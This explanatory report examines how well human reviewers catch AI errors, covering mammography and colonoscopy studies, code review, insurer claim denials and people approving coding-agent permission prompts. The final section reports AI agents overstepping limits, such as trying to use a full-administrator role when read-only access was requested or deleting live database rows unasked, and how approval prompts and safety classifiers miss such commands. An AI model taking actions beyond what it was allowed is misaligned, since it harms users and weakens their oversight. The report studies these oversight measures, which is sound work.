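Researchers sometimes build participants' trust in a system before showing them wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study, for example, in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. The wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy, even among very experienced radiologists. No real AI produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a new product. Radiologists who had used a tool for a year might have learned where it tends to fail, or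 might have stopped checking it.

Other features of these studies make people look better than they are. Participants know they are being studied, which tends to make people careful. They also have more time. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while the specialists in the Chinese trial finished a whole consultation in about three minutes.

Planted errors are also much more common than most real ones. They made up half the recommendations in the earlier wound paper, 12 of the 40 test suggestions in the mammogram study and four of the 18 drafted messages. Someone who keeps running into mistakes has more reason to look for them than a doctor whose drafting tool is wrong once in a hundred messages.

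Older experiments may be a poor guide to language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the answer deserves and so makes automation bias more likely. The paper calls this plausible but reports finding no direct test of it. A simple test would be to show some doctors a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and others the same diagnosis as a well-written paragraph.

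The difficulty of the errors may matter more than any of this, and it could make the real rate higher or lower. Researchers can plant an error in any case, including one most doctors would find easy. A real system's mistakes may cluster in difficult cases, such as a rare disease that looks like a common one. Doctors are also more likely to get those cases wrong, so they would miss more of the real errors than of the planted ones.

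The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning that they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A doctor who checks a system's output may spot a simple mistake at once. But after seeing the system handle a difficult case correctly, she may trust it with an easy one and not check.

Automation bias is therefore likely to vary between tools, even among the same doctors. A hospital that seeds errors to measure how often its doctors catch them could use mistakes its drafting tool has actually made, so that the test includes the kinds of error they will see in practice.

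## Does expertise protect a reviewer?

Experienced professionals usually catch more wrong AI outputs than beginners do, but in some experiments they still got roughly a third to a half of those cases wrong. Their advantage also depends on skills that may fade once an AI does much of the work.

### What "competent" usually means

A reviewer can be an expert in three different things:

- **The subject.** A radiologist knows what an early cancer looks like on a mammogram.
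- **The AI's failures.** She might know that a particular tool tends to miss cancers in dense breast tissue.
- **Checking.** She has practice at reading someone else's conclusion and looking for what is wrong with it, as an auditor does.

Rules and risk documents mostly treat expertise as subject knowledge. "Clinician reviews every draft" specifies a profession, and the FDA's criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires somewhat more, in that overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do. Neither that article nor Article 26 expressly requires practice at finding errors. One reason may be convenience, since a hospital can confirm a doctor's licence in minutes but would have to test her to learn how well she checks drafts.

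Most experiments compare people by years of experience or stage of training, so they are mainly evidence about subject knowledge.

### An experiment with mammograms

The mammogram experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

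The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
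| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the tool's suggestions were right, so a hospital that audited them under those conditions would see little reason to prefer the experienced ones. Experience made a large difference only when the tool was wrong. Even then, the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, chose the wrong category more than half the time.

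Inexperienced radiologists were also much more easily swayed towards a category that was too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. In a clinic, that kind of mistake could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

The suggestions did not come from a real AI, but that may matter less than it seems. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

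The 30% error rate in the test cases is a bigger problem, because the results don't show how radiologists would treat a tool that is rarely wrong. The researchers also acknowledged that they had not compared these readings with ones done without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. So some of the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists may reflect how much the correct suggestions had helped them. The figure for the very experienced group is based on 60 readings by five people.

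### Do later studies agree?

In a 2026 study, a team led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, used a real AI but shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category without the participating radiologists' knowledge. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, the least experienced followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations and the most experienced followed 30.0%. The pattern is the same as in 2023, but the gap is smaller. There were only two radiologists at each experience level, and the percentages represent 25 and 18 decisions out of 60.

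A University of Nottingham study compared readers' performance with and without AI, a comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Ten professional mammogram readers from the NHS breast-screening service worked without AI first, then used a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The researchers chose many cases that the tool had got wrong. The readers made more omission errors when they used it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, their median detection rate for cancers the tool had failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

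The same readers did better with the tool on healthy patients it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% on their own. A reader can look at a marked area and decide it is harmless, but nothing on the screen directs her to a cancer the tool missed.

In two other studies, experience protected people almost completely. One of them, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly flagged as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable. With the false flags, they rated only 7 that way. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the flags.

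The other study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), involved 20 radiology trainees. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They all read 15 invented cases, which ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked, and recommended what to do next. Each case came with an AI estimate of the chance of cancer. Some trainees saw an estimate that fitted the case, and the others saw one that differed from the fitting estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points.

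With a misleading estimate, the junior trainees' share of correct recommendations fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. In the cancer cases it fell from 92% to 48%. The senior trainees barely changed, scoring 90.7% with good estimates and 89.3% with misleading ones.

Those figures come from ten people at each level, and they can't separate the effect of the breast rotation from that of extra years in training. The trainees also read written descriptions instead of images, so someone who knew the terms could see when the estimate contradicted the report beside it without spotting anything on a scan.

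That may explain why the senior trainees resisted bad advice better than radiologists with 15 years' experience had in 2023. The trainees' AI made large mistakes, and the contrary evidence was in plain words. In the Milan study, where the recommendation was off by only one category, even the most experienced pair followed nearly a third of the bad advice. Expertise seems to protect a reviewer best when the error conflicts with something she can recognise. This is an inference from small studies of different tasks, none of which tested it directly.

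When AI is right, it may also help less specialised staff the most. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* mentions a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. A hospital could reasonably respond by having generalists read more mammograms. Its risk assessment should then treat human review as a weaker mitigation, because generalists would probably catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than specialists would.

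### Learning how a tool fails

A reviewer can't always learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. The Epic Sepsis Model warned hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers then examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

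Many of the clinicians who received those alerts knew a great deal about sepsis. But each saw one patient at a time, and nobody told them about the cases in which the model gave no alert. To show its reviewers how a tool fails, a hospital has to collect results across many patients and share them. General courses are a poor substitute, since physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training still followed wrong advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

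Teachers can give students practice at checking AI output. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest giving medical students a case with an AI-generated list of diagnoses, some of them plausible but inconsistent with how the body works, and having the students criticise the list. They don't report a test of whether this makes people better reviewers.

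### What happens when reviewers stop doing the task

Bainbridge worried that operators who only monitored a plant would lose the skills they needed to take over. A reviewer faces a similar risk. For example, some colonoscopy systems mark possible polyps on the screen, and a doctor can catch the ones the AI misses only if she can still find polyps herself.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs of deskilling at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma,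 a growth that can become cancer.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

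The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may hurry, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the scope. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing data important. She also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment.

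With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than without it in the same months but less than before the system arrived. If their skills had declined, the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. But a heavier caseload could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced people were unlikely to change much in skill over so short a period. They make this point to rule out other trends over time, but it also counts against the idea that doctors lost skills built over decades in three months. A change in habits or attention seems more likely, and the researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less focused and less motivated. Such a change might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

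van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, object to treating any such change as damage. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, people practise that part less and can give more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work with it switched off.

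The letter's argument is sound for a task that staff can hand over entirely. It is less reassuring when the hospital also relies on the same doctor to catch polyps the AI misses, because she then has to keep her ability to find them. In a reply printed with the letter, the study's researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

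The longer-term concern is that some people will never acquire the skill, which Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling". In their example, a student has a language model list the possible causes of a patient's breathlessness and so never learns to tell heart problems from lung problems. The senior trainees who resisted misleading risk estimates had spent years working through cases. If AI does that work for the next group, a hospital's future reviewers may have the same qualifications but catch fewer errors.

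### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Subject knowledge helps least when the AI knows more than the reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who used it evidently did not benefit from much of what it got right, although the trial did not establish why.

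Suppose that an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 75% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 300 of every 1,000 questions, and the AI will be right on 225 of those and the doctor on 75. If she always keeps her own answer when they disagree, she corrects 75 errors but introduces 225, and if she always accepts the AI's, she corrects none. On another 25 questions both are wrong, and because they agree, nothing prompts her to look again.

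Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to override the AI, though it is worth investigating. To improve on the AI's answers, the doctor needs evidence of which 75 cases she has right, such as a test result the AI did not have.

The effort of checking is a separate obstacle. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis in a complicated case can take much the same reasoning as making one. Even a doctor who is able to do that may not have time to do it for every case. According to Liu and colleagues, people become more likely to defer to an AI as its output gets harder to verify.

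A reviewer who can't redo the work can still check parts of it. Suppose that a family doctor receives an AI-drafted treatment plan for a patient with a rare disease she has never treated. She could check:

- **Its sources.** Does the guideline it cites exist, is it current, and does it recommend this treatment for patients like hers?
- **Its consistency.** Is the dose in the summary the same as the dose in the instructions, and does the conclusion follow from the reasons given?
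- **Its fit with the facts.** Does the plan use the patient's actual weight and kidney function, and does it account for her allergies and the other drugs she takes?

These checks require much less knowledge than writing the plan, and they can catch serious mistakes. In the Dutch case described earlier, the clinician corrected the advice after seeing which test the stool sample was for.

But a plan can pass all three checks and still be wrong. The guideline may be real and the dose consistent, even though the patient has a different disease that a specialist would have recognised. The family doctor is unlikely to notice that a diagnosis is missing if she has never heard of it.

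A hazard log should therefore name the checks the reviewer can make. For example, a hospital can test the claim "Doctor confirms the dose against the patient's weight, allergies and current drugs." This claim supports a lower likelihood score for dosing errors, but not for choosing the wrong treatment.

For errors that the reviewer can't detect, the assessor needs evidence about the AI itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of one system for diabetic eye disease on 900 people, with no specialist re-reading the images at the clinic. The system correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and 90.7% of those who did not. An assessor could base a likelihood score on those figures without assuming that a reviewer will catch the system's errors.

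## What happens when there is more to review and errors are rare?

A reviewer who could recognise an error may still miss it because she has too little time for each item, or because errors have become so rare that she no longer expects one. Adopting a better AI system can cause both problems at once, since it may produce more output with fewer mistakes. Hiring more reviewers helps only with the first problem, because it allows more time for each item but leaves errors just as rare.

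### Less time for each item

A reviewer who spends an entire eight-hour day checking AI outputs has 8 minutes for each output if there are 60, but only 1 minute if there are 480. Breaks and interruptions would leave less time for each.

If a proper check takes four minutes, she can either check all 480 outputs for one minute each or check only 120 of them properly. Suppose that 24 of the 480 are wrong, and that she catches 80% of errors in a four-minute check but 30% in a one-minute check. Brief checks of everything would catch about seven errors. Full checks of a random quarter would catch about five, but if she could pick out a quarter that contained half the errors, she would catch nearly ten.

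The better option depends on how quickly her hit rate falls as she speeds up. Partial checking at least makes the hazard log less misleading, because it would show that nobody looked at 360 of the outputs. If she glances at all 480, the log can still list every one as reviewed by a person.

A lawsuit against Cigna, an American health insurer, concerns claim reviews that allegedly took about a second each. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", picks out claims that don't meet the criteria in its coverage policies, such as having the right diagnosis code. A doctor then signs off on the denials. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, reported from company documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months,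 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours if each review had taken a minute.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that PxDx speeds up approval of covered care, and that its doctors can work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflect the medical evidence. It says the doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information on the claim, and can reverse a denial on appeal. The patients suing Cigna describe the same process as "superficial rubber-stamping" of denials in batches. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna has also called the suit "baseless" and said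 that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

The court has not yet decided who is right. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the patients' claim for denied benefits but let the suit proceed in part. The surviving claims allege a breach of fiduciary duty and a violation of California's unfair competition law. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed giving the other two until 29 October to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The trial is currently scheduled for November 2027.

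Even if the 1.2-second figure is right, the denials could still have been correct. When a policy plainly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor may need only a moment to confirm it. But patients would then be relying on the accuracy of the policy and the codes. A risk assessment could not credit a doctor who never opened the medical file with catching a denial that was wrong because of something in it.

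### Why people miss rare errors

The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that a reviewer may do worse late in a long session than at the start. Separately, research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

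Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, links this effect to two changes in behaviour. People want stronger evidence before they report a target, and they stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. They also typically raise fewer false alarms.

If the same thing happens to a doctor whose drafting tool is nearly always right, she will read each draft more quickly and need stronger doubts before she rewrites it. She will then miss more of the wrong drafts, but she will also introduce fewer errors into correct ones.

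*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) gives a more hopeful account. People who seldom saw a target began to answer faster, and they often answered "no" even though they knew a target was there. When they could correct their last answer, they could catch these mistakes. A hospital might get a similar benefit by briefly delaying messages so that a doctor can take back one she has just sent. This would help with slips, but not with errors she never noticed.

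Particular kinds of error can be much rarer than errors in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, note that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, while fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one specific sign of it. They conclude from data on millions of searches that searches for exceedingly rare items are highly prone to error. A doctor reviewing drafted messages might likewise see hundreds of harmless mistakes for each one that could kill someone.

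In all of these experiments, people searched pictures, usually for something they knew to look for. A doctor reading a draft has to notice mistakes that could take many forms, and she may read it closely anyway because she wants to fix the tone. The effect probably applies to reviewing drafts to some extent, but an assessor shouldn't copy the miss rates of 7% and 30% into a hazard log.

### Can a more accurate AI leave more errors?

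If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, making an AI more accurate can cause its reviewer to miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Fewer errors may still get through, because the AI makes fewer. In the luggage experiment, the share of tools that people missed rose about fourfold when tools became 50 times rarer, but the number they missed fell from 35 to 3 per 1,000 pictures.

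If the number of outputs stays the same, fewer errors get past review as long as the reviewer's miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the AI's error rate falls. In the earlier example, a doctor reviews 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and catches 80% of the errors, so she misses 10. If a new version of the tool makes half as many errors, she will miss fewer than 10 as long as her miss rate, which was 20%, stays below 40%. The table shows what happens when it reaches 40%, and when the hospital also uses the tool for more messages.

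| Situation | Drafts | Wrong drafts | Hit rate | Errors missed | Missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 10 |
| Half the error rate, same hit rate | 1,000 | 25 | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| Half the error rate, lower hit rate | 1,000 | 25 | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| As above, with three times the volume | 3,000 | 75 | 60% | 30 | 10 |

An assessor who assumed the hit rate would stay at 80% would expect the new tool to halve the number of missed errors. In the third row, that number stays the same. In the last row, each patient is as safe as before, but the hospital sends three times as many wrong replies.

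A large enough improvement in the tool's accuracy removes the problem. If the new tool made only 10 errors in 1,000 drafts and the volume stayed the same, patients couldn't receive more wrong replies than before, even if the doctor caught none of the errors.

A full count of errors would also include those the doctor introduces into correct drafts, which should become fewer as she grows more reluctant to intervene. The tool's remaining errors might be more dangerous. A tool that stopped misspelling drug names but still overlooked blood clots would have a lower error rate without being much safer.

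### A software company that tripled its output

Software companies have much more work to review than before. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

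The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

The table shows how review changed over the study.

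| Type of review | Share of pull requests before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, but the total had grown so much that the typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these approvals. That reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, so most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

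The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Volume also grew to about three times its earlier level, so there were roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes. Soon after the company set its target, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Towards the end of the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

A reviewer who approves code without comment may have skimmed it, or may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Reviewers seem to have taken some care over the AI-authored code they did examine. After controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from the first human review to a merge or rejection.

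### Did quality fall?

The available measures show no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which are pull requests that reverse an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company. Among developers who adopted AI, reverts grew 1.4 times while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-authored code soon after merging it. Within a week, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The two effects did not differ significantly after one week or after two, which suggests that these authors were busier in general rather than fixing bad code.

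These results are evidence against the concern that quality collapses when people review less. The new automated reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people used to catch, or the AI may have made fewer such errors. Human review may also never have caught many of the bugs that lead to reverts.

The researchers still call these measures coarse, for several reasons:

- They could not see which files each change touched, so they could not link a fix to the change that had caused the bug. They counted only fixes by the same author in the same repository, which leaves out repairs by colleagues.
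- Reverts and quick fixes don't capture bugs that nobody has found yet, service failures, or code that will be hard to maintain.
- The share of reverts can fall simply because the number of other pull requests has grown.
- Developers may have used AI for safer changes, which would make AI-authored code look better than it is.

With AI use at its April 2026 level, developers also submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, a larger increase than for pull requests overall. They may have been fixing a backlog of old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, but the researchers had no data to distinguish the two.

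The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that less human review caused an immediate disaster at this company. It doesn't provide a hit rate, because nobody knows how many errors the pull requests contained. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other companies may not see the same growth in output.

Open-source projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined merged pull requests written by AI agents for public projects. The share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to, by early 2026, near the usual rate of about 14% for human-written code. Part of the difference may be that open-source maintainers can often leave a contribution waiting, while the company's engineers had a target to meet.

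Even this trend depends on what counts as review. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the agent to write it. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Agarwal and colleagues also note that their trend conflicts with another study, in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

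### How software teams respond

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses. Among developers who could compare their work before and after AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier; 47% said that reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common, and 19% said they had become less common. One interviewee said of people waiting for their code to be reviewed, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

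Subtly incorrect code had become more common for 40% of the developers and less common for 26%. Some interviewees described changes that passed their tests but would have caused trouble elsewhere in the product. The developers did not describe errors as having become rare, and lack of time may be a bigger problem for these teams than the rarity of errors.

Of the developers surveyed, 82% had used AI for review, and most of those asked about its effects thought it had made their reviews better and faster. But people who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads may lead people to adopt the tools, so the difference doesn't show that the tools made it harder to keep up. Of the users asked, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

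Some teams have also assigned more people or hours to review, which 31% of survey respondents had done or seen done. Others block pull requests that are too large or complex (18%). In the same survey, 57% said they had become more selective about what they examined within a pull request, and 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could add most value.

The most popular measure was to expect authors to review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to do so. Of the developers asked, 41% had used this measure or seen others use it, and 27% named it as one of the two most helpful. The next most popular, named by 26%, was to give the reviewer more information about what the author intended. These are developers' opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures led reviewers to catch more errors.

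Self-review should save the reviewer time by removing obvious mistakes, and some interviewees hoped it would let them concentrate on design. But the remaining errors would be fewer and probably harder to spot, so the reviewer could catch a smaller share of them even as the code improved. A team would have to count the errors that reached the finished product to know whether self-review had helped.

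## Do people stop harmful actions when they approve an AI agent's steps?

People often fail to stop harmful actions when they approve an AI agent's steps. In an experiment published in August 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people approving a coding agent's commands stopped about one dangerous command in seven. An automated check stopped about eight in nine of the same commands. Anthropic sells the automated check, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but studies by other researchers also find that people approve many actions they had reason to refuse.

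### What a permission prompt asks of a person

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer. Before some of these actions, it shows a permission prompt, and the developer allows or refuses the action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command.

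To judge a command, the developer has to know what it will do, whether it belongs to the task she set, and whether she could undo it. The approval prompt may include none of this information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found that most prompts in products people use show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 incident reports the paper analysed. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

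In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught this, but a person reviewing the step would have caught it only if they knew what the role allowed.

Sometimes a reviewer needs information from an earlier step to recognize that an action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

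Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the next step, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw a screen that quoted the user's original limits and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps approved 24.2%.

Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, so the second group was somewhat more suspicious in general. But d′, which measures how well people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so the extra information evidently helped. It also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend nearly half an hour longer on them.

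### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the August experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring.

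The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

That decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start. Either way, fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A company that drastically cut the number of prompts might return to that early rate, but the safeguard would still be weak.

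### Would a person catch what the classifier misses?

A company could keep the person as a second check behind the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
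| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' and the classifier's checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught 6. Chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall this large, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

The classifier blocked 937 commands (89.0%), and adding the testers' refusals raises the total to 943 (89.6%). A team that relied on reviewers like these testers would have blocked 800 more commands by adding the classifier.

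### How far to trust these numbers

The post announces a product change that the results support, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in them. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in an environment built for the study. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, and less reason than its owner to know which files mattered. A developer may well react differently to a command that would wipe her own database, so 13.6% could be too low for people at work.

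The post doesn't give the experiment's false-block rate, the share of harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked. This is a serious gap, because a hit rate means little without it. The post also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If many testers saw the same command, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate cases.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills the first gap with other data. The version of the classifier it describes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch these mistakes in their own work.

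In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Users should be able to judge whether they agreed better than any classifier can, since they know what they meant. Anthropic calls the switch to automated checking "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

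### Approval rates and real sessions

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, so users could approve 97% whether they reviewed prompts carefully or not at all.

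The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They are therefore willing to refuse Claude when they have something they can judge, such as a plan that describes the work before it begins. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't mean that users are good at spotting dangerous plans.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, in which the classifier makes the decisions, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those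 in auto mode.

These sessions are real, unlike those in the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Someone working on a live database may choose manual approval because the work is risky, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if they reviewed well.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of each kind of session its safety system flagged. If, hypothetically, the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would mean about six serious cases with manual approval and seven with auto mode, which would reverse the comparison.

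### What other researchers have found

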